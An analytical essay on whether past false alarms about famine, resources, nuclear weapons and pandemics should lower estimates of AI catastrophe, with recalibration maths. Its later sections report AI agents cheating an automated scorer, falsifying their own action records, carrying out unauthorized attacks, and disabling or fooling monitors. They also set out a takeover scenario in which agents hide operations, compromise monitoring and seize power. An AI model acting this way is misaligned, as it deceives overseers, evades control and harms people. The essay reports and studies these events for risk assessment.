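| Little corrects the problem automatically | Yields rose and fertility fell | Prices corrected most shortages | Deterrence, which states chose | People change their behavior | Up |
| Experts underestimate the pace | No, overestimated deaths | No, overestimated scarcity | No, expected too many new nuclear states | Yes, for COVID-19 | Up, mainly for near dates |
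| Small versions have already happened | Bad harvests, which misled | Price rises, which misled | False missile alerts | Animal viruses, most of which fizzled out | Up somewhat |
| Forecasters build the technology | No | No | Some did | Rarely | Little change |
| The danger can resist correction | No | No | Human enemies can | Viruses evolve but don't plan | Up, by a disputed amount |

### What would slow AI down as it became more dangerous?

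With food and metals, the problem itself set off much of the correction, without anyone having to agree that a disaster was coming. Scarcity raised prices, and parents had fewer children after child mortality fell.

AI doesn't become more expensive as it becomes more dangerous. A more capable model is usually more useful, so customers pay for it and the developer can afford to build the next one. Epoch AI estimates that the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI grew about 4.8-fold during 2025. Customers will stop paying for a model that harms them, such as an agent that deletes their files, but they have little reason to stop when it harms other people. Markets failed to correct pollution for the same reason.

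Governments can intervene, as the United States did in June 2026 when it suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. A 2025 study of biological risk suggests that such measures could help a great deal. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* asked 46 experts for the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median was 0.3%, rising to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. It fell back to 0.4% if AI companies also stopped users from getting around their safeguards and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. These medians imply that the two measures would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk. However, companies and legislators have to adopt them, whereas the price of copper rises in a shortage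 without any legislation.

The public has reacted slowly. In the survey that Epoch AI analyzed, the median forecaster expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025. The actual figure was about 0.6%, up from 0.4% a year earlier. Opinion can change quickly after an accident. Coxon's resignation post drew 110 million views two months after the first of the 2026 incidents. American utilities canceled dozens of nuclear reactors after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, although orders had already collapsed for economic reasons. A similar reaction to AI would probably need an accident that frightened people but left them able to respond.

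Any correction also has to be fast enough. If a problem doubles at regular intervals, then by the time a response takes effect it has grown by a factor of

2^(delay / doubling time)

At 2% annual growth, world population would double in 35 years and grow by about half during a 20-year response. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reports on its blog that the length of the hacking tasks AI can complete alone has been doubling every few months. If it doubled every four months, it would increase 64-fold during the two years it might take to pass a law. Task length is not a measure of danger, and the trend may not last. Still, the treaty restricting CFCs came 13 years after the first warning about them, and a delay that long would matter much more for AI.

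Some problems with AI can be corrected unusually quickly. A developer can withdraw a model from its own servers within hours, which nobody can do with a virus. But once the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, it can no longer withdraw the model because others can run their own copies.

### From too optimistic to too cautious

The first AI researchers expected much faster progress than they achieved. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. For decades, AI forecasts were usually too optimistic.

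Recent panels have mostly made the opposite error, underestimating AI progress. The XPT's participants did so on all four of its resolved questions about AI progress. The table includes forecasts from other exercises.

| Question | When forecasters answered | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH, a set of competition problems, by June 2022 | 2021 | 12.7% | About 50% |
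| When AI would match a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test | By early 2025 | After 2030 | By April 2025 |
| Chance that AI solves, or substantially helps to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2030 | August–September 2025 | 20% | Happened in September 2026 |
| Best score in 2026 on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a programming test | November–December 2025 | 14% | At least 33% |
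| Longest software task that AI completes 80% of the time, by the end of 2026 | April–May 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May |

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that many forecasters thought a score above 20% on the MATH question was extremely unlikely. In a follow-up contest for 2023, forecasters again underestimated progress, and AI experts did so by more than the others. The closest parallel in the earlier cases is the spring of 2020, when most experts underestimated how many people COVID-19 would kill.

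A forecast about the Millennium Prize problems shows how a base rate can mislead. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for each of seven unsolved problems, and mathematicians had solved only one by 2025. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that the median forecast among 277 experts was a 10% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve one by 2027, and a 20% chance by 2030. Semafor's *OpenAI agents find proof to $1 million Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that OpenAI set about 10,000 agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, on 28 August 2026, and that they solved it within 88 hours.

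One solution in 25 years is a rate of 4% a year, which implies about a 9% chance of another by the end of 2027 and 19% by the end of 2030. The experts' forecasts nearly matched these figures, even though the past rate was for human mathematicians. Many of those who gave low forecasts cited this record. Some also pointed out that the institute waits at least two years before awarding a prize, so their low numbers partly reflected the rules rather than the mathematics. The outcome doesn't make a 20% forecast a terrible miss, since events given a 20% chance should happen one time in five. A quarter of the experts had given at least 50%, and the result favors their forecasts over the median by 2.5 to 1.

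The programming forecast is a weaker example than it looks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, which the experts had not expected until the end of 2030. A reader noted in the comments that the test had 15 problems and GPT-5.2 solved five. The four best earlier models had solved one each, but together they had solved three different problems, so the jump from one to five exaggerates how much AI as a whole had improved.

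A long list of surprises about language models also contains fewer independent cases than it appears to, as did the forecasts of famine that shared one theory. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026), an audit of the evidence on AI progress, found that repeated observations depended heavily on a few sources and that revised tests did not always keep the same scale.

People who expect very fast progress have made errors too. Several staff of the AI Futures Project, which published the *AI 2027* scenario, took part in the 2025 survey. The project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that three of them came 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413, but that each did worst on a question where he had expected too much progress. Elon Musk wrote in December 2024 that AI was increasingly likely to surpass any single human's intelligence by the end of 2025, but it did not do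 so across the board.

LEAP's panelists have begun to adjust their timelines. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. If they do, the median forecast date is 2050. If the panel still underestimates the pace of progress, powerful AI will arrive earlier than it expects, which mainly raises the risk of a catastrophe occurring by 2030 or 2050.

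### Why fast progress does not confirm catastrophe

Under LEAP's conditional forecasts, someone who became certain of rapid AI progress but accepted the experts' other figures would raise their estimate of the chance of a catastrophe by 2050 from 2% to 5%. Anyone whose estimate is higher must also think that powerful AI is more dangerous than these experts do.

Many people who expected rapid progress also expected it to go well. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has said that AI may help cure all disease. The Navier–Stokes result supports his view of AI's abilities as much as it supports Hubinger's, so it doesn't show which of them is right about the danger.

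Research on biological weapons has examined whether greater AI ability would lead to greater harm. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study, the median expert thought the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic would rise from 0.3% to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey.

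The nonprofit Active Site then tested whether AI helped people in a real laboratory. It gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three core tasks in reconstructing a virus, and let only some of them use AI models. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues compare the results with the forecasts of 77 superforecasters and specialists.

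| Group | Forecast success without AI | Forecast success with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

If the two groups were about equal in size, about five novices succeeded without AI and about four with it. The trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit, but a 27% success rate would have meant about twenty successes. The models dated from mid-2025, and some had no biological safeguards. Forecasters who learned the result expected 7% of novices to succeed with 2026 models and 11% to succeed with 2030 models.

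Parry and colleagues also found that, before the trial's results came out, the median forecast put the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 at 0.3%. By then, AI had passed the test that was expected to raise the risk to 1.5%. The two surveys had different participants and slightly different questions, but the contrast suggests that forecasters respond more strongly to an imagined advance than to a real one. After Parry and colleagues' forecasters saw the trial's results, their median forecast fell to 0.2%.

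### AI warnings that have come due

The best-known failed warning about AI concerned the elections of 2024. That January, the World Economic Forum reported that the experts it had surveyed ranked false information as the most severe global risk of the next two years, and it stressed AI-generated content and elections. In an early incident, a robocall using a fake Joe Biden voice told New Hampshire Democrats not to vote in the primary. But researchers found little evidence that AI changed the result of any major election. Narayanan and Kapoor examined 78 cases of AI use in elections and found no intent to deceive in half of them. They argued that people could have made most of the deceptive material cheaply without AI.

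In 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse. It released the model nine months later because it had seen no strong evidence of this. Withholding the model was a precaution, so it doesn't count as a failed forecast, but the danger at that stage was small.

Some warnings about AI proved too mild. In the survey that Epoch AI analyzed, the median forecaster gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high during 2025, and it did. But the rating measures what a model could help someone do, and no attack followed from the change.

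None of these warnings concerned the death of a tenth of humanity, so they provide little evidence about the most extreme estimates. But they suggest that forecasters tend to leave out the obstacles between a new ability and widespread harm.

### What the incidents of 2026 add

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents' hacking skills when some of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigate. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test. The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that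 they could cheat it.

Later that month, AISI noticed unusual data transfers during one of its own tests. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes sustained, unauthorized action by AI agents against real people and organizations. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) counts 19 such actions, including attempts to insert malicious code into an open-source project and to create fake online identities. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off some safeguards, so the test doesn't show how often ordinary users would encounter such actions.

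In October 2026, AISI published a follow-up examining why one of the models, Anthropic's Mythos 5, pursued a supply-chain attack, which reaches its targets through software they rely on. In September, AISI had found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra also carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations, and did so more often than OpenAI's earlier models.

Human error contributed to other cases. Anthropic's *Alignment assessment cybersecurity incidents* describes four in which testers told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a faulty setup had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic then used Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts that showed signs of internet access, and found no other case as serious. Serious incidents therefore seem rare per run, though a review by a different system would be more reassuring.

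How far the incidents should move an estimate depends on how much more likely they were in a world heading for catastrophe than in a safe one:

new odds = old odds × P(incidents if catastrophe is coming) / P(incidents if it is not)

If these events were twice as likely in the dangerous world, a 5% estimate becomes 9.5%. If they were only 1.2 times as likely, it becomes 5.9%. A skeptic can argue for the lower ratio, because a program trained to score well will often exploit a badly designed test, and AISI reported cheating in all its hacking evaluations. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that she had not expected the scale, the cooperation or the efforts to alter records. Her surprise doesn't settle the ratio, because the attack is evidence for the pessimists only if they had thought it more likely than the optimists did.

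Some past events that looked like early signs of catastrophe were false alarms. Ehrlich treated the bad harvests of 1965–66 as the start of a world food crisis, and American officials expected a million deaths after swine flu killed one soldier. But the ozone hole and the hurricane that narrowly missed New Orleans in 1998 were real warnings. In both cases there was a known mechanism that could produce the larger disaster, whereas researchers still disagree about whether such a mechanism exists for AI.

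### Forecasters who build the technology

*The Population Bomb* and *The Limits to Growth* described problems that the forecasters had not caused. Many of the people who warn about AI are also building it, which fits Recht's description of their scenarios as design documents. The nearest precedent is Richard Garwin, who helped design the hydrogen bomb and later put the chance of a nuclear explosion in an American or European city at 20% a year. He understood the weapon as well as anyone, but he could not infer from that how often terrorists would obtain one.

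AI developers' inside knowledge seems to help most in predicting what their systems will soon be able to do. In January 2025, Hassabis said that DeepMind and a team of mathematicians were close to solving a Millennium Prize Problem, within "a year or year and a half". That June, the Clay Institute's president said AI was very far from producing anything serious on those problems. According to LEAP, many of the experts with high forecasts cited Hassabis. A rival company found the solution about 20 months after his statement.

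Insiders have been worse at predicting how society will use AI. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. AI now reads many scans well, but hospitals still employ radiologists and want to hire more.

Commercial motives affect claims about speed and danger differently. A developer that promises rapid progress can raise more money, so investors and the public should discount such promises. Warnings of danger can make a product sound powerful and may lead to rules that smaller rivals can't afford. But they can also bring restrictions and frighten customers, which is why tobacco companies and many other industries played down their products' dangers. This makes AI developers' warnings hard to dismiss as advertising, especially those from people like Coxon who resigned to give them.

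Ideology may matter more than money. Some researchers joined AI companies because they already believed AI was dangerous, much as many of the XPT's experts had ties to effective altruism. Others with the same belief refused to join. We don't know which group is larger, so we can't tell whether this selection raises or lowers the level of worry among a company's staff.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found only small and rarely significant differences between industry professionals, computer scientists, economists and policy specialists in their forecasts of AI's progress and effects. This is a weak test of whether AI developers' employees forecast differently, because only about a quarter of the industry group worked for a leading developer. Leaders of the top AI companies differed from all four groups, predicting human-level or superhuman AI between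 2026 and 2029. They have the best access to unreleased models and the most to gain from excitement about AI, so the difference could reflect either better information or self-interest.

Outside investigators can reduce the need to trust the companies that build AI. METR and another research organization published a 91-page account of the Hugging Face attack on the same day that OpenAI published its own 37-page account (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026). METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, and OpenAI could remove confidential details. METR also acknowledges that it worried about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators. It wants companies to log all such incidents and examine the worst ones closely (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*).

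### Can the danger resist correction?

The most important claimed difference is that an advanced AI system might deliberately prevent people from correcting it. A copper shortage doesn't adapt when people open mines, and viruses evolve around vaccines without planning to. Among the earlier domains, only nuclear weapons involved opponents who could anticipate a defense.

Safeguards that work well against ordinary faults would be weaker against an AI system that can fool them. Suppose a company runs three checks, each of which misses 10% of faults. If the misses are independent, only one fault in 1,000 gets past all three. But if an AI system has found a method that fools every check in the same way, one in ten may still get through, and a fourth check of the same kind would not help.

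Narayanan and Kapoor argue against this picture in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to change the world as much as electricity did, but over decades, because organizations adopt new methods slowly. They think people can keep control with familiar tools such as audits, monitoring and limits on what a system may do. On this view, an AI accident is a reason to fix the safeguards, as people have done with aircraft and power stations.

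Some evidence supports them. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested four models and found no confirmed sabotage of safety research. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) concludes that agents routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete hard tasks, but that METR knew of no egregious attempt to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. The report also found that monitoring systems caught many harmful actions, though their quality varied and agents could disable or fool some of the systems.

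The Hugging Face attack came a month later and was closer to what the pessimists fear. Agents studied how to alter the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained successful small-scale falsifications. The agents were targeting the automated scorer, not human overseers, but people might read the same records. One commenter on Cotra's article thought "rogue agency" might be the wrong description, because hiding information can be a useful way to complete a task. That is a fair account of the motive, but a system that hides its actions to pass a test is still harder to correct.

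The attack also exposed a gap in the normal-technology argument. Slow adoption protects hospitals and power companies from systems they haven't installed, but these agents were already running inside the company that built them. Cotra describes how a takeover could begin inside such a company. Agents would set up a hidden operation on its computers, compromise its monitoring and recruit each new generation of models, until they controlled AI development. In her account, they could then seize power because governments and armies had come to depend on AI.

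Cotra's last step does require wide adoption, so Narayanan and Kapoor's argument applies to it. If armies adopt AI slowly and keep it away from critical weapons, agents that controlled an AI company would have much less to seize. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether people would notice and stop the agents while they were still confined to one company. According to URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, a summary of an earlier METR assessment, agents could plausibly have started small unauthorized operations by early 2026 but could not have made them robust against a determined shutdown.

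LEAP's experts don't fully accept either view. In the spring of 2026 they gave a 35% chance that AI's impact by 2040 would be comparable to electricity's, and another 35% that it would be greater. At the end of August 2026, Cotra made the more specific forecast that within six months the leading agents would probably be able to set up a hidden, persistent operation. Investigators could test that ability in a controlled setting after February 2027. If nobody had found a real operation by then, that would be much weaker evidence than a test result, because an operation that worked as she describes would be hard to find.

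## How much should the record change an AI risk estimate?

Past forecasts can justify lowering a 10% estimate of AI risk, but too few of them can be scored to show by how much. In an illustrative calculation, the estimate falls to about 2.6% for a reader who thinks the domains of those forecasts closely resemble AI, and to about 7.8% for one who doesn't. That range may not narrow much in the next few years. When two opposed groups of forecasters looked for questions whose answers would bring them closer together by 2030, one of the best they found would close about a twentieth of the gap.

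### Expected and observed disasters

Most of the famous false alarms, including Ehrlich's, Russell's and Snow's, can't be used to compare expected and observed disasters because they had no stated probability. Garwin's forecast is also left out because he gave an annual rate with no end date. The table lists eight forecasts that had both a probability and a date. It uses specialists' figures and the longest deadline that has passed.

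| Forecast | Probability | Did it happen? |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear attack by 2015 (Lugar's survey) | 20% | No |
| Major biological terrorist attack by 2015 (Lugar's survey) | 20% | No |
| Major chemical terrorist attack by 2015 (Lugar's survey) | 15% | No |
| Dirty bomb in a city by 2015 (Lugar's survey) | 40% | No |
| Nuclear weapon used in combat by 2022 (experts in 1997) | 11% | No |
| Bird flu spreads efficiently between people by 2008 (medical experts) | 15% | No |
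| Global recession caused by the Y2K bug (Yardeni) | 70% | No |
| Over 250,000 US deaths from COVID-19 in 2020 (disease modelers) | 45% | Yes |

The probabilities add up to 2.36, so about two of these events should have happened if the forecasters were right, but only one did. This gives a deflation factor of about 2.4, meaning that the stated probabilities were 2.4 times too high on average. But this could easily be chance. Even if every probability in the table was correct and the events were independent, there was a 24% chance that no more than one would happen.

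The first five forecasts cover many of the same years, and fewer terrorists or calmer governments would make all five events less likely. If we count them as a single forecast at their average of 21%, the expected number of events falls to 1.51 and the deflation factor to 1.5.

Small changes to the list matter just as much. Without Yardeni, an economist forecasting a computer fault, the shorter list has 0.81 expected events and one actual event, so the forecasters look slightly too optimistic. If the Ghouta sarin attack counts as chemical terrorism, two of the original eight events happened and the factor is 1.2. With only one event, the 95% range for the forecasters' probabilities runs from ninety times too high to less than half what they should have been.

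One fair objection is that this list leaves out the worst forecasts because they didn't include numbers. If we add Ehrlich, the Paddocks and Snow at an assumed 95% each, the expected number of events rises to 5.2 and so does the factor. But these additions show only that people who were nearly certain of disaster were wrong, not that people who say 10% should have said 2%. A correction should therefore depend on how confident the forecaster was.

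### The recalibration formula

Statisticians often make such a correction with the formula

logit(p') = a + b × logit(p)

Here p is the stated probability and p' is the corrected one. The logit of a probability is the natural logarithm of its odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), so it is 0 for 50% and about −2.2 for 10%.

The term a raises or lowers every forecast. If a is −1, the formula multiplies the odds by about 0.37, which turns 10% into 3.9%. The term b controls how much weight the formula gives the forecaster's confidence. If b is 1, the differences between forecasts don't change. If b is below 1, the forecaster was overconfident, and the formula moves high and low forecasts closer together. If b is 0, the formula ignores the forecasts, and if b is above 1, it makes them more extreme.

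A statistician estimates a and b by finding the values that make the actual outcomes most probable. The next table shows the results for four pairs of values, assuming the eight forecasts are independent.

| a | b | Chance of these eight outcomes | A 10% forecast becomes | A 1% forecast becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3.3% | 10% | 1% |
| −1 | 1 | 7.1% | 3.9% | 0.4% |
| −1.95 | 0 | 4.9% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
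| −0.5 | 2 | 4.7% | 0.7% | 0.006% |

The best of these four pairs fits only about twice as well as the worst. The last two fit almost equally well, but under one the forecasts are worthless and a 10% forecast falls to 0.7%, while under the other they are too cautious and it rises to 12.5%.

There are too few disasters in the record to estimate b well. We need to see whether disasters happened more often when forecasters gave them high probabilities, and a single disaster can't show a pattern. A common rule of thumb is to have at least ten disasters for each term in the formula, or twenty in this case. More forecasts of disasters that didn't happen would help to estimate a but would reveal little about b.

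### Applying the correction to a 10% estimate

The data don't determine a correction, so a reader has to choose one partly by judgment. A simple way is to consider dividing the estimate by 1, 3 or 10, which turns 10% into 10%, 3.3% or 1%, and to give each factor a weight. Someone who thinks forecasts about terrorism and influenza are a poor guide to AI should put most of the weight on 1, while someone who sees the same habits of exaggeration in every domain should put more on 10.

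| Reader | Weight on 1 | Weight on 3 | Weight on 10 | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 70% | 20% | 10% | 7.8% |
| Undecided | 33% | 33% | 33% | 4.8% |
| Skeptical | 10% | 30% | 60% | 2.6% |

These weights are invented, but the skeptical reader's are already generous to the skeptical case, because the scorable forecasts suggest a factor nearer 2 than 10. Even a reader who was sure the factor was 10 would only lower a 10% estimate to 1%. Going from 10% to well below 1% requires an argument about AI itself in addition to these past forecasts.

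Large errors in forecast death tolls don't justify dividing a catastrophe's probability by larger factors, because they are errors in the size of an event. Ehrlich's forecast of famine deaths was about fifty times too high, and the projected death toll from a New Orleans hurricane was at least 18 times too high. But the flood that experts had forecast did happen, so dividing its probability by 18 would have made that forecast worse.

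Lowering an estimate to account for past false alarms can also count the same evidence twice. Many superforecasters start from base rates and know about those false alarms, so their estimates already reflect some of this record. The correction makes more sense for someone who reached 10% purely by thinking through how an AI catastrophe might happen.

### Why low estimates need a different correction

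The record does not justify dividing every estimate by the same factor, such as 3 or 10, which would turn 0.12% into 0.04% or 0.012%. Experts underestimated COVID-19 deaths, changes to national borders and AI progress, and superforecasters underestimated AI progress by more than the experts did. Showing that forecasts of 0.1% are too high would also take about 3,000 independent cases in which the forecast event did not happen.

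If forecasters are overconfident, low estimates should go up. In *Expert Political Judgment*, about 15% of the events that experts gave little or no chance happened, and about 27% of their "sure things" did not. If "little or no chance" meant 2% and a "sure thing" meant 98%, the formula fits those results with a = −0.37 and b = 0.35. With those values, it would raise a 10% forecast to 24% and a 0.12% forecast to 6%.

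Those numbers don't apply to human extinction, because surprises are much more common on Tetlock's questions about politics and economics than on questions about the end of humanity. But the example shows that correcting for overconfidence can raise an estimate that correcting for alarmism would lower. A skeptic who corrects only for alarmism assumes that low estimates are reliable.

### What the next few years can show

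Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance of catastrophe over ten years. If the risk is constant, that implies a chance of 1 − 0.9^0.4, or 4.1%, over the first four years. If a rival gives 0.3% for the same four years and no catastrophe occurs, the result favors the rival by 1.04 to 1. At these rates, it would take about 235 years without a catastrophe to favor the rival by ten to one. The first four years would favor the rival even less if the first forecaster expected most of the danger late in the decade.

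Forecasts with higher probabilities and nearer dates are more informative. If the predicted event doesn't happen, that favors a rival forecaster who gave it a tenth of the stated probability, and the last column of this table shows how strongly. If the event does happen, that favors the original forecaster by ten to one in every case.

| Forecast | Deadline | Probability | Odds for the rival if it doesn't happen |
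|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills a tenth of humanity (XPT experts) | End of 2030 | 0.35% | 1.003 to 1 |
| AI kills everyone, at 10% a decade | After four years | 4.1% | 1.04 to 1 |
| Nick Bostrom affirms that artificial general intelligence exists (XPT experts) | 2030 | 9% | 1.09 to 1 |
| AI misalignment ends normal life (Shlegeris) | November 2027 | 20% | 1.2 to 1 |
| Catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities (MIT study) | September 2030 | 21.5% | 1.2 to 1 |
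| Superintelligence able to overthrow the government (Christiano) | November 2027 | 33% | 1.45 to 1 |

The one-year estimate comes from Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, quotes him as seeing a "very real possibility (maybe 20%)" that within a year AI misalignment stops people from living normally, either because they are dead or enslaved or because of side effects such as a major war. Five days later, Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*, attributed almost the same words to Paul Christiano. Shlegeris is the more likely source, since Wennerberg describes the post in which he wrote them and a journalist's reply to it.

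Shlegeris's event is much broader than extinction, so it is easier to observe. It is also easier to dispute, because if a war breaks out in 2027, people may disagree about whether AI caused it. His annual figure happens to match Garwin's 20% a year for a nuclear explosion in a Western city. If Shlegeris repeated his forecast every November and the event did not happen, after about eleven years the record would favor a forecaster who said 2% a year over him by ten to one.

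Christiano's forecast is about what AI will be able to do, assuming nobody slows its development. Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), an interview, gives his estimate as a one in three chance within a year. An AI with the forecast abilities might not attack anyone, so the forecast could come true without a catastrophe.

Other prominent warnings can't be tested this way. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%, but sets no deadline. According to Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI could take over the entire internet in 6 to 12 months. That warning has a near deadline but no stated probability.

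### The 2030 deadline in the MIT study

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the MIT study, experts put 18 of 24 AI risks at 10% or more under business as usual. The highest averages were 21.5% for dangerous capabilities and 21% for weapons and cyberattacks. The experts also gave 18% to AI concentrating power in a few hands and 12.8% to false information. Assuming practical, cost-effective measures, they lowered dangerous capabilities to 12% but still put all 24 risks at 5% or more.

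How much a quiet 2030 would count against these experts depends on how the risks overlap. If 18 risks each had exactly a 10% chance and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%, leaving a 15% chance of a quiet 2030. If they all tended to happen together, the chance of at least one could be as low as 21.5%, the highest estimate for any single risk, leaving a 78.5% chance of a quiet 2030. The researchers did not ask for the combined probability, and they warn that the risks are probably correlated.

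People may also disagree about whether 2030 passed without a catastrophe. The study's definition of catastrophe covers intangible harms, such as a global collapse of democracy, as well as deaths and financial losses. The researchers raised the financial threshold from $10 billion to $100 billion because some of the risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage each year. A $100 billion loss to AI-assisted fraud would meet the definition but provide very little evidence about extinction. The experts also rated only the risks they knew about, so each risk may have attracted raters who were especially worried about it.

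### Testing the speed of AI progress

Forecasts of AI's abilities will resolve sooner than forecasts of catastrophe. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed progress. The term means roughly that an AI company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. If "probably" means 60% and a skeptic says 10%, the arrival of such a system by the end of 2027 would favor the forecasters by 6 to 1, and its absence would favor the skeptic by 2.25 to 1.

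This group, the AI Futures Project, already has a short record. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked the numerical forecasts in their *AI 2027* scenario and found that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. They later raised the figure to about 75%. So they overestimated the pace, but by much less than a factor of 3 or 10. This record is more relevant to correcting AI forecasts than the record on famine, though it covers only the speed of progress.

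### A search for questions that would settle the dispute

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people concerned about AI and 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes the project as an adversarial collaboration. The participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The definition covered extinction and a near-permanent collapse of civilization, but not a loss of human control without such a collapse.

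The two groups read background material, debated online and held video calls in pairs. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The skeptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates did so because governments and the public had begun to respond to AI risk, not because of the skeptics' arguments.

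Each group could summarize the other's case fairly well, so misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the gap. Disagreements often persist elsewhere too. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, only about 34% of participants clearly reported that someone's beliefs had changed.

The groups and the researchers came up with about 250 ideas for "cruxes", questions whose answers would change people's estimates. They made forecasts on the most promising ones. The table shows six of these, with each group's median estimates of the chance of a yes by 2030 and the chance of catastrophe if the answer was yes.

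| Question | Chance of yes: concerned | Chance of yes: skeptics | Risk if yes: concerned | Risk if yes: skeptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% | 1% |
| Major powers declare war on each other and fight for a year | 11.5% | 2% | 40% | 0.2% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 3% | 6% | 0.1% |
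| The median superforecaster gives AI extinction at least 5% | 30% | 5% | 28% | 1% |
| AI solves novel math problems | 10% | 20% | 20% | 0.12% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year | 25% | 10% | 25% | 0.1% |

Learning the answer to the first question would reduce the disagreement between the groups the most. For a typical pair of opponents, a skeptic at 0.2% and a concerned participant at 22.9%, the researchers calculated that it would shrink the gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.48 on average, or by about 5%.

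That average includes a case where the gap would widen. If evaluators found these abilities, the concerned participant would go up to 30.5% and the skeptic only to 0.22%, a gap of about 30 points. The gap would shrink only if evaluators did not find them, in which case the concerned participant would drop to 19.4%. The typical skeptic would react more strongly than this one, going from 0.1% to 1%, but most of the disagreement would remain.

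Low estimates are hard to move for a mathematical reason. A forecaster's current estimate should equal the average of the estimates they would hold after learning each possible answer to a question, weighted by how likely they think each answer is. A skeptic who gives catastrophe a 0.1% chance therefore can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of learning something that raises it to 1%. If they thought that was more likely, their estimate should already be higher.

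The groups also wanted different evidence. For each, the most informative question was whether people on its own side would change their minds. The concerned group wanted to know whether researchers could solve the technical problem of controlling AI, while the skeptics wanted to know whether anyone would develop technology capable of killing everyone. If alignment researchers halved their risk estimates, the concerned group would lower its own, but the skeptics would not change theirs.

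The question about novel math problems shows that a surprising advance can have little effect on a risk estimate. OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem appears to be the kind of result the question described. The skeptics had thought such a result twice as likely as the concerned group had, but neither group expected it to raise its estimate of catastrophe much, and the concerned group's estimate would have fallen slightly.

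The first question is still open. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a post marking the first anniversary of the book of that name, Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026) write that groups of agents worked together in the summer of 2026 to gain resources and internet access. But for the answer to be yes, agents must also be able to evade shutdown outside the laboratory, and METR judged early that year that they still could not.

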